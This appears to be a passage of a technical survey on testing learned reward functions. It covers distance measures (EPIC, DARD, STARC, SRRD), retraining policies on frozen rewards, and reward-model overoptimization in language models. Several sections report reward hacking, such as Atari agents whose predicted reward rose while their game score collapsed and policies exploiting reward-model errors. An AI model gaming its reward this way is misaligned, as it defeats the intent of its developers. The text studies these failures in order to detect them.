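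A DARD distance also has no fixed meaning across tasks. A distance of 64 accompanied a 60% loss of return in Reacher, while a distance of 110 accompanied no loss in Bouncing Balls, so no single pass mark would work for both.

Training on the true reward gives the lowest return in the Bouncing Balls columns. Its shaped copy has the same optimal policies, but shaping guides the agent as it learns, so the agent reaches a higher return with the same amount of training. A retraining test would therefore rank the true reward last here.

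Wulfe and colleagues also repeated the DARD calculation with a transition model learned from data. Most distances hardly changed, except in Reacher with expert rollouts, where the regression reward's distance fell from 184 to 143. The model's predictions tended to place the arm's tip too far from the goal, clearly outside the region that earns the bonus, so they left out many of the borderline cases in which the learned and true rewards differ most.

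### Where DARD fails

DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions earn nearly the same reward, as they do in PointMaze, where the agent moves very little in one step. Wulfe and colleagues learned a reward for PointMaze by regression. Its DARD distance from the true reward was 195 on random rollouts and 480 on expert rollouts, while its EPIC distances were 15 and 34. They then made each time step five times as long, which increased the differences between neighbouring transitions. The DARD distances fell to 16 and 48, much closer to the EPIC distances of 6 and 25.

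Policies trained on this reward in the original maze returned −8.0, while those trained on the true reward returned −4.7. This is a modest loss in a task where bad rewards lead to about −30, so DARD exaggerated the problem. Because Wulfe and colleagues tested only one learned reward in the maze, the experiment can't show whether DARD would also rank several rewards incorrectly.

In another experiment, they drew 128 rewards for Reacher by giving random weights to the distance from the goal, the size of the arm's actions and the goal bonus. Rewards at a larger DARD distance generally produced policies with lower returns. Much of this came from the sign of the bonus. When it was negative, the policy learned to stay away from the goal, a failure that almost any test would catch.

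Some of the exceptions were rewards with almost no penalty for large actions. On random rollouts they were far from the true reward, because a random policy takes large actions all the time. But a policy trained on one of them took large actions for only a few steps, reached the goal and then stayed mostly still, so its return was high. These false alarms did not appear on expert rollouts, which consist mostly of small actions near the goal. Random rollouts produced them because they had too many transitions that the optimized policy doesn't make, whereas they missed Mirage because they had too few of the transitions that it does make.

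### STARC on random environments

The experiments so far each compare only a few learned rewards. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They drew two random rewards, moved from the first towards the second in 16 equal steps, and compared the first reward with the one at each step, so the pairs range from nearly identical to unrelated. They found the best policy for each reward with an exact planning method, so imperfect training doesn't distort the results as it did in the maze.

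The regret for each pair of rewards was the return lost by using one reward's best policy under the other, as a share of the range of possible returns, averaged over both directions. The correlation with this regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. For STARC, it was 0.856 when both size and difference were measured using squares, and 0.873 when both were measured using absolute values.

Skalse and colleagues tried 223 measures, combining different canonicalizations with different norms. Some norms weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count. This amounts to changing the coverage distribution, and the table shows how this affects the correlation with regret.

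| Canonicalization | Squares, all transitions equal | Squares, weighted by probability | Absolute values, all equal | Absolute values, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With squares, ignoring impossible transitions raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, which closes more than half of its gap to STARC. Ignoring them makes no difference to STARC, because VAL gives a transition the same value whatever the next state is. Much of STARC's advantage over EPIC in this experiment therefore comes from not counting impossible transitions.

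The correlation depends on both the canonicalization and the way the evaluator adds up the differences. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a measure that isn't a STARC distance. It removes shaping with a value function, as VAL does, but it doesn't average over next states, and it weights the final comparison by probability. DARD's canonicalization reaches 0.861 with the same norms. Some combinations do much worse, and EPIC's canonicalization drops to 0.052 with an unsuitable pair of norms.

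Skalse and colleagues drew the reward of every transition independently, and about five in six of those transitions are practically impossible. A distance that counts impossible transitions therefore includes a lot of noise. The differences between the two rewards in each pair are also spread evenly over the environment, whereas learned rewards tend to be accurate where data are plentiful and wrong where data are scarce. The experiment includes no rewards of that kind and nothing like Mirage. The 16 steps between two rewards give closely related results, so the 49,152 comparisons represent only 3,072 independent pairs.

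Skalse and colleagues also estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, where they had to rely on samples. They compared the true reward with four hand-written rewards and did not train any policies.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second, less important target added | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
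| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but an equivalent reward comes out at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, which Skalse and colleagues attribute to sampling noise. Noise also makes any two rewards look less related than they are, which would explain why the negative reward comes out below 2. Including a shaped copy of the true reward in a comparison of learned rewards would at least show how large the noise is.

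### SRRD: recognising equivalent rewards

In the first of SRRD's two main experiments, Nyanhongo and colleagues took a reward and a shaped copy of it on a 20 by 20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls. They sampled the two rewards along separate sets of 1 to 2,000 random rollouts and computed the distance between the samples. The correct distance is always zero. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD, and DARD generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the samples covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, however many rollouts there were, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that ignores shaping. Neither of the two main experiments measures the return of a policy trained on a reward.

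This experiment tests only for false alarms, because every pair in it is equivalent. A distance that always gave zero would get a perfect score.

The second experiment tests whether a distance can both match and separate rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues created agents with distinct behaviours, computed several rewards for each agent from its trajectories, and checked whether a reward's nearest neighbours belonged to the same agent. They used seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. For example, with StarCraft II's own game scores as rewards, SRRD identified the agent 76.5% of the time, DARD 69.5% and EPIC 67.4%.

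Identifying which agent a reward came from is a different task from predicting the regret of a policy trained on it. A classifier would be right to group two rewards from the same agent even if they shared an error that ruined any policy trained on them.

### Held-out data and expert behaviour

Developers who don't know the true reward tend to rely on held-out comparisons and expert behaviour to judge a learned reward. Experiments where the true reward is known show how both can mislead.

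When Wulfe and colleagues learned a reward for Reacher from preferences, they chose dataset sizes that gave the reward networks similar training and validation losses, and they used the validation loss to decide when to stop training. This guards against memorising the training sample, but not against errors outside the distribution that both samples come from. Policies trained on this reward lost most of their return.

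In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically by learning rewards from preferences in several simulated tasks. Some of the learned rewards had very low test error but produced poor policies. Causal confusion means that the reward relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't make it good.

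Suppose a robot arm feeds a patient, and in 98% of the training comparisons the arm that delivers the food also moves more slowly. A reward that favours slow movement ranks 98% of these comparisons correctly. It also ranks 98% of the held-out comparisons correctly, because slowness and success are linked in the same way there. But training a policy on this reward breaks that link, because the policy learns to keep the arm still and the patient gets no food.

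Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features, noise in the preferences and missing information about the state can make such confusion worse. Optimizing a confused reward tended to push the policy away from the reward's training data, towards behaviour with high learned reward but low true reward.

Expert behaviour has the same weakness. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They found rewards that matched the true reward on expert transitions by relying on incidental features of the environment. In a game where an agent collects a coin, for example, a reward might respond to the agent standing in the corner where the coin usually lies. An expert goes to that corner only when the coin is there, so its rollouts can't show whether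 the reward responds to the coin or the corner. Inspecting the reward may reveal the mistake without new rollouts, but they also found that saliency maps often highlight changes in reward that don't matter.

Two rewards can also get different held-out scores even when they have the same optimal policies. For example, held-out likelihood, the probability that the learned reward gives to people's choices on the test comparisons, depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose two clips differ by 1 in true reward and people choose the better one 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the true reward gives to their choices is then 0.56. Tripling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it makes the predictions overconfident and lowers this mean to 0.43, which is worse than the 0.50 from guessing. Ranking accuracy avoids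 this problem because it doesn't depend on scale, but it doesn't protect against causal confusion.

### Small tasks and perfect labels

The learned rewards in these experiments were trained on unusually good data. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues used ten million time steps for regression and five million for preference learning, all labelled by the true reward. Human labels are scarcer and contain mistakes, some of them systematic. If people consistently overrate a kind of behaviour, the learned reward overrates it too, and still matches held-out labels from the same people. The PointMaze results can't show how a test performs in that situation, because the labels always match the true reward.

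Gleave and colleagues also used the true reward to select which AIRL rewards to test. They trained each one five times and kept the version with the highest true return, which a developer who didn't know the true reward couldn't do. They point out that this favours AIRL, but its rewards still did worst.

The small number of learned rewards is another limit. PointMaze has only four, two good and two bad, and a test can separate the good from the bad but still be unable to choose between two plausible candidates. Skalse and colleagues use thousands of reward pairs, but none of those rewards was learned from data. No experiment described here compares all four distances with policy returns on the same set of learned rewards.

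Task size matters most for coverage. In a maze with one wall, alternating between two policies is enough to reach the far side. A task with many objects or several agents has far more places where an error like Mirage could occur, so finding it takes more rollouts. Human demonstrations could replace the expert in the mixture, but the evaluator would still have to guess how a trained policy will depart from expert behaviour.

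## Experiments that train a new policy on a frozen reward

Many reward-learning methods train a policy while they are still changing the reward. "The optimized policy's rollouts" can therefore mean rollouts of that policy or of a new one trained from scratch after the reward has stopped changing. In the retraining test, the evaluator freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it and scores that policy with the true reward.

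The two kinds of rollout can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward. In the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the companion policies of the two AIRL rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. Someone who looked only at the companion policies would have judged both rewards excellent. But the new policies, whose poor returns the last section reported, averaged −27.3 and −30.7.

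This is less surprising given how AIRL works. It trains a classifier to tell the companion policy's transitions from the expert's, derives a reward from the classifier, trains the companion on that reward, and repeats. At each stage, the reward only has to move the companion from its current behaviour towards the expert's. The final reward need not guide an untrained policy, which makes mistakes the companion stopped making much earlier in training.

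Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the companions' transitions and fail on the different transitions that a new policy takes. This may overrate the rewards, because on expert rollouts the EPIC distance of the state-and-action reward was 930 out of 1,000, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.73 with the true reward. Some of that distance may come from the impossible transitions included in EPIC's averages, but a companion can evidently do well with a reward that looks bad even near expert behaviour.

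### Atari games after the labels stop

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the retraining test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent first imitated recorded human play. It then trained on a reward model while an annotator compared 25-step clips of its play, and the reward model kept learning from the new comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the game score. A full run used 6,800 comparisons and 50 million agent steps. For the test, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it for another 50 million steps.

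The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside the reward model, even though a frozen reward model should make a game easier to learn because the target no longer changes. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose during training while their game score collapsed, because they had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

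Checking the learned reward on the companions' play revealed little of this problem. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward for agents from successful runs. When the labels came from the program, the two generally matched well over 1,000-step stretches, but less closely over 25 steps. The researchers link the loopholes to this weaker short-range match, which an agent can exploit in games where the model's rewards are badly timed. For example, a model might give reward a few frames before the agent picks up a treasure. Comparing whole clips wouldn't reveal the mistake, and an ordinary player passes through those frames once. An agent that hovers there could collect the reward repeatedly.

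Companion policies also exploit errors in the reward model, and their scores sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose. But the exploitative play then appeared in the next batch of clips, the annotator rated it lower, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and they conclude that online feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari. This is good evidence about the companion, but it gives much less assurance about the final reward model, because a new agent may try things the companion never tried.

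### Better companions, worse rewards

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make new policies fail. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. Each reward-learning run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, with simulated labels that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. They varied how long the companion policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, for a total of one to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same.

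For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training raised the companion policies' returns but lowered those of the new policies, so ranking the settings by the companion policies' returns would have put them in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons for an explanation. In an example dataset from a one-million-step run, the segments covered the whole range of true reward. In one from an eight-million-step run, they were concentrated at the high end, so most comparisons were between two stretches of good running. They hypothesize that the reward model overfits to this region and learns little about the transition from stumbling to running. The companion policy no longer needs guidance through that transition, but a new policy does because it starts with random movements.

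The results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. A more direct test would change the mix of comparisons, for instance by adding segments of poor running, while keeping the companion's training the same. The returns also don't show what is wrong with the reward. It may be higher for some useless movement than for running, or it may be highest for running but not rise gradually as an untrained policy gets closer to running. In the second case, a policy that already runs fairly well could still learn from the reward.

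The effect did not appear in a 10 by 10 gridworld where the agent has to reach a corner. New policies earned about the same returns when the companion had trained for longer, even though the learned rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small task the companion either finds the best policy in every round or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

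The way they obtained the new policies may also matter. In HalfCheetah they trained a new policy by trial and error, whereas in the gridworlds they directly calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward. This calculation doesn't start from random behaviour, so it doesn't need the reward to guide an untrained policy.

### How an ensemble removed the failures

A second gridworld did produce failures, which are easy to explain because the grid is small. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20 by 20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. McKinney and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 random seeds. When the reward was a single neural network, some new policies did much better than the policies trained alongside the reward, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

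The companions spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. The network's outputs there were nearly arbitrary, and some were very high. If the highest exceeded every reward inside, the best policy for the learned reward was to leave the room. Because the experimenters calculated the new policies directly, poor training can't explain these failures.

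They then used the average of five networks as the reward. They trained each network on its own random resample of the comparisons and rescaled its outputs separately. With this ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its companion.

Averaging works here because the networks agree where they have data and make different mistakes where they don't. Suppose all five give 5 to a cell inside the region with data, while one gives 10 to a cell outside it and the other four give that cell 0. A policy trained on the network that gives 10 goes outside. The average for the outside cell is only 2, so a policy trained on the ensemble stays inside. If the five errors are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five networks share, such as one caused by systematic mistakes in the labels.

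Using an ensemble determined whether anyone could reuse the reward, but this effect was almost undetectable from the companions' behaviour because their returns hardly changed. McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles may not help as much in larger tasks. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments don't settle the question because they used a single network.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

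Learned rewards can also still work when a new policy is trained on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects simulated preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction. The method discourages any change when the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method targets overestimates by tending to lower the reward of the worse trajectory instead of raising that of the better one.

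They tested the repaired rewards in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. New policies trained with different random seeds came close to the best achievable return in all three. This may be because the method resets the policy to the reference policy at the start of every round. Each round is then a small retraining test, and the next comparisons penalize whatever the new policy exploited. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, a single companion kept improving and soon stopped producing poor behaviour to compare.

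Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than those in the repair rounds. The traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. During repair, each insulin policy had trained on 150 batches of 10,000 steps, so the comparisons had corrected the reward only against policies with about that much training. The researchers advise retraining for the same number of steps. This is sensible, but the number of steps is a crude measure of how hard a policy has optimized a reward. A faster algorithm could find the same loophole within that many steps. The test also used only three seeds per task, which is enough to show that the repaired rewards can train new policies but too few to estimate how often they would fail.

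### A wrong reward that passes

A learned reward can also pass a retraining test despite having the wrong rule, as Michaud and colleagues showed. In their gridworld, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two opposite corners. They fitted a network to the true rewards along expert rollouts, then tested it on images they had edited by hand. When they erased the goal, the network gave a reward of about 1. It had learned to give 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise, which works in the original task because the agent hides the goal when standing on it.

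They then put goals in both corners, so that one remained visible even after the agent reached the other. The learned reward for success fell from 1 to about 0. Yet in both versions of the task, policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The network gave slightly negative rewards when both goals were visible, so covering one was still the best thing to do.

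The reward caused almost no regret in these two environments, so the retraining test gave the correct result for them. But Michaud and colleagues describe a third environment in which the reward would fail completely. If some object removed every goal from the grid, the learned reward would send the agent to that object, and the true return would be zero. Testing in a second environment, the natural precaution against this kind of error, would not have helped here, because the second environment has to contain the situation that the reward gets wrong.

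### Reward faults and training faults

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of poor performance. The reward model may fit the data badly, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, the labels may contain mistakes, or the annotators may want something other than the game score. Generating labels from the true reward removes most of the last two problems, but telling the first two apart requires further checks.

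One check is to repeat the training with several random seeds. The HalfCheetah experiment trains five policies on each of ten rewards. Differences among policies trained on the same reward come from luck in training. If the averages for the ten rewards differ by more than this luck can explain, the rewards themselves differ in quality. Training only one policy on each reward would mix these two sources of variation. But repetition can't reveal a systematic weakness in the algorithm. An algorithm that explores too little to find the goal will fail with every seed, even on a perfect reward.

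To address this, the evaluator also trains baseline policies on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps. In PointMaze, this baseline had a 95% interval from −6.04 to −4.46, so the algorithm can solve the maze, and the returns near −30 are due to the AIRL rewards. If the baseline had also been near −30, the evaluator could not have concluded anything about the AIRL rewards from this test.

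However, the baseline isn't an upper limit, as Bouncing Balls showed. In an earlier comparison by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on learned rewards averaged 19 points in Pong and 52,000 in Private Eye, while agents trained directly on the game score averaged 11 and 42,500. In Hero, agents trained on the game score did better, with 106,000 points compared with 35,000 for those trained on the learned reward.

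The most informative check compares returns under the learned reward. The evaluator takes a policy that is known to be good, such as the expert or a successful companion, and scores both it and the new policy with the frozen reward:

- If the new policy has a higher learned return but a lower true return, the reward ranks the two policies wrongly and is at fault.
- If the new policy has a lower learned return as well, the training missed a policy that the reward itself rates higher. The reward may still have other errors, but this failure doesn't reveal them.

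The Atari loopholes look like exploitation of the learned reward, since the predicted reward kept rising as the score fell. Comparing learned and true returns would also clarify the decline in the insulin task. If the learned return rose while the true return fell, the policies were exploiting the reward, but if both fell, training had become unstable. The same comparison in HalfCheetah would help show whether the reward misleads new policies or just gives them too little guidance.

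### When the retraining test is worth its cost

The main advantage of retraining, as with Mirage, is that training searches for overestimates in the learned reward. Comparing the new policy's true return with the best achievable return also includes any loss from underrating the best policy, which the new policy's rollouts alone can't show.

How much the search finds depends on the optimizer. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. A reward that passes with a weak algorithm may therefore fail with a stronger one. A reward that passes after short training may also fail after longer training, as with the three Atari agents, whose scores dropped only once they had learned to exploit the reward model.

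The test also requires a lot of training. The HalfCheetah experiment needed 50 new policies for every setting, and the Atari test needed 50 million steps for every game. Outside simulations, there is no true reward to train a baseline on, so it is harder to tell why a new policy behaves badly.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on what the developer intends to keep. McKinney and colleagues point out that someone who only needs a policy for the training environment can keep the companion policy and discard the reward. The companion's rollouts are then the right ones to test, although the method has in effect learned a policy, not a reward. Retraining is necessary when someone plans to reuse the reward, for example with a better algorithm or a different network. The test should then use the algorithm and environment planned for that reuse, with at least as much training.

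## Language-model experiments with a simulated true reward

A retraining test needs the true reward, which nobody has for language models. Developers can ask people to rate the trained policy, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that these ratings have the same weaknesses as the human labels that trained the reward model, so both can miss the same error. Researchers avoid this problem by using one reward model as the true reward. They use it to label comparisons, measure the ranking accuracy of other reward models, and score the policies trained on those models.

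### From transitions to responses

A reward model usually scores only a finished response, so the simplest approach is to treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action that ends the task. The training data are then the comparisons used to fit the reward model. Expert behaviour corresponds to reference answers written by people or by a stronger model. Rollouts of the optimized policy are responses sampled from the language model after training, and a coverage distribution is a pool of responses from many models. Evaluators also often sample from the reference policy, which is available before any training.

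Potential shaping becomes very simple here. The potential must be zero once the task ends, so shaping can only add some function of the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the best policy, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. It also doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because people compare two responses to the same prompt and f(x) cancels. The training data therefore contain no information about f.

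Evaluators should compare scores only within a prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses with true rewards 9 and 8, and a hard prompt has two with true rewards 2 and 1. A reward model scores the four responses 8, 9, 1 and 2, in that order. The correlation between its scores and the true rewards is 0.96 across all four responses, yet it scores the worse response higher for each prompt.

EPIC's canonicalization removes this problem and does little else. No reward follows the response, so apart from a constant the formula reduces to

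C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

where Y is a random response to the same prompt. In the example, the canonical scores have a correlation of −1. DARD's formula and the VAL version of STARC reduce to the same subtraction if they average over the same responses. The choice between these distances therefore matters much less here than in a maze, and the evaluator mainly has to choose the responses.

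### How far optimization moves the policy

Developers usually maximize the learned reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref:

E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy for a prompt, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

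where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

The density ratio between the optimized and reference policies is thus exp(r/β)/Z(x). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, Z is at least 1 and the ratio is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The ratio gets close to this limit only when a response scores 1, is very rare under the reference policy, and almost all other responses score 0. If the reference policy gives such a response one time in a thousand and all others score 0, the ratio is 957, and the optimized policy gives that response about 96% of the time.

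Best-of-n sampling changes the policy without training it. The model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response can be picked only if it is among the n, so its probability rises at most n-fold. If scores never tie, a response that scores higher than a fraction u of all responses becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000.

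The four-outcome task from the theory section shows both effects. Outcome X makes up 0.1% of the data and has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 2.

| Optimization | Share of X | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.5% | 0.38 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.43 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 16% | 0.29 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 68% | −0.49 |
| Best of 10 | 1.0% | 0.58 |
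| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 0.45 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | −0.41 |

Every row uses the same learned reward, with the same accuracy on the training data, but mild optimization improves the policy while strong optimization ruins it.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse how this reweighting turns reward errors into lost reward. Let e = r̂ − r be the error. Add it gradually, so that π_t is the KL-penalized optimum for r + te as t goes from 0 to 1. The average true reward for a prompt then changes at the rate

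Cov(r, e)/β,

where the covariance is over the responses of π_t. An error that is equal for all responses has zero covariance and does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour bad responses over good ones among those that the policies along this path produce, and the harm grows as β shrinks.

Their bound on the lost reward is

(2M/β) × D × (root-mean-square error after the best constant shift),

where M is the largest size of the true reward and D measures how well the data cover the policies along the path. Higuchi and colleagues also find a trade-off in β. A lower value moves the policy towards the highest rewards but amplifies the errors, so a given amount of data supports only a certain range of β. They prove this for an idealized case with normally distributed inputs and a true reward that depends on a single hidden direction, so it explains the mechanism but can't supply a safe β for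 an actual language model.

### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the simulated true reward a standard method. Their true reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimized a language model against each trained reward model with best-of-n or with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They subtracted a constant from each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

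As optimization increased, the true reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy,

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

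KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n before producing the same improvement or the same damage. Some changes to a policy also raise the divergence without affecting the reward.

Noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a higher learned reward always raises the true reward on average, only by less than it appears to. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive what ranking accuracy would imply in this case. Their integral works out to a simple formula for the share of the apparent gain that is real:

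share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14…, and the angle is in radians. An accuracy of 65% gives a share of 21%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. If this were the whole story, held-out accuracy would be all an evaluator needed.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the optimized policy may then write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Comparisons drawn from the initial policy measure the noise well but contain few such answers.

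The experiments did give weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. This supports held-out testing, but the conditions were favourable. The test pairs came from the policy that the experiments then optimized, and all the reward models had the same architecture and source of labels.

Labelling new samples from the current policy should delay the fall in true reward. If a and b stay constant and the distance d is split evenly across k rounds of relabelling, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra true reward of b × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their curve and did not test it by running the relabelling rounds.

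Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the reference policy is at most about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)).

A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't guide further optimization.

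Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, while M itself explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns from more comparisons clearly diminish. In the theoretical model, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The experiments trained no policies. They tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses and a reweighting of the same responses by exp(r/β), so they leave out any response too rare to appear in such a sample.

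### Which test responses predict regret

Wen and colleagues tested how the choice of test responses affects the link between accuracy and regret. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each model. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured ranking accuracy and the share of the achievable improvement that the optimized policy obtained.

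The rank correlation between the two was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO on the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise reports that benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with samples from a single model.

| Source of the test responses | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
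|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark (several models) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B, the model they optimized | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Responses from the model the researchers were about to optimize gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. Most of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty of 0.03 to 0.05 in each single-model figure. Wen and colleagues conclude that evaluators may not need to sample from the optimized model. But these responses come from the model before optimization, so the experiment tests the reference policy's distribution, not the trained policy's.

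In another experiment, Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted regret best for best-of-n, while pairs of a very good and a middling response predicted it best for PPO. They explain that PPO optimizes harder and moves the policy toward the top of the ranking, so the reward model has to be accurate there. This supports testing on the kind of responses the optimized policy will produce, and suggests that an evaluator can approximate them by choosing good responses from any model.

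How well accuracy predicts regret can also depend on the prompts used to measure accuracy. In the best-of-n experiments, regret on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other subjects. This pattern did not appear with PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others. Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised accuracy's correlation with regret, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

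Learned rewards of similar accuracy led to very different outcomes. Best-of-n hardly ever reduced the true reward when one reward model served as the true reward, but with another in that role, it reduced the true reward for nearly all the learned rewards, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Because all ten reward models differ only in their randomly flipped labels, their errors probably vary less than those of reward models from different developers.

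### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also be accurate on the right responses and still train a policy badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low variance in the model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. This variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on their order.

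Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample responses, then make those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If all likely responses score nearly the same, the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given rise in average reward grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance of these scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as long. The bound applies to a rise in the true reward as well as the learned one.

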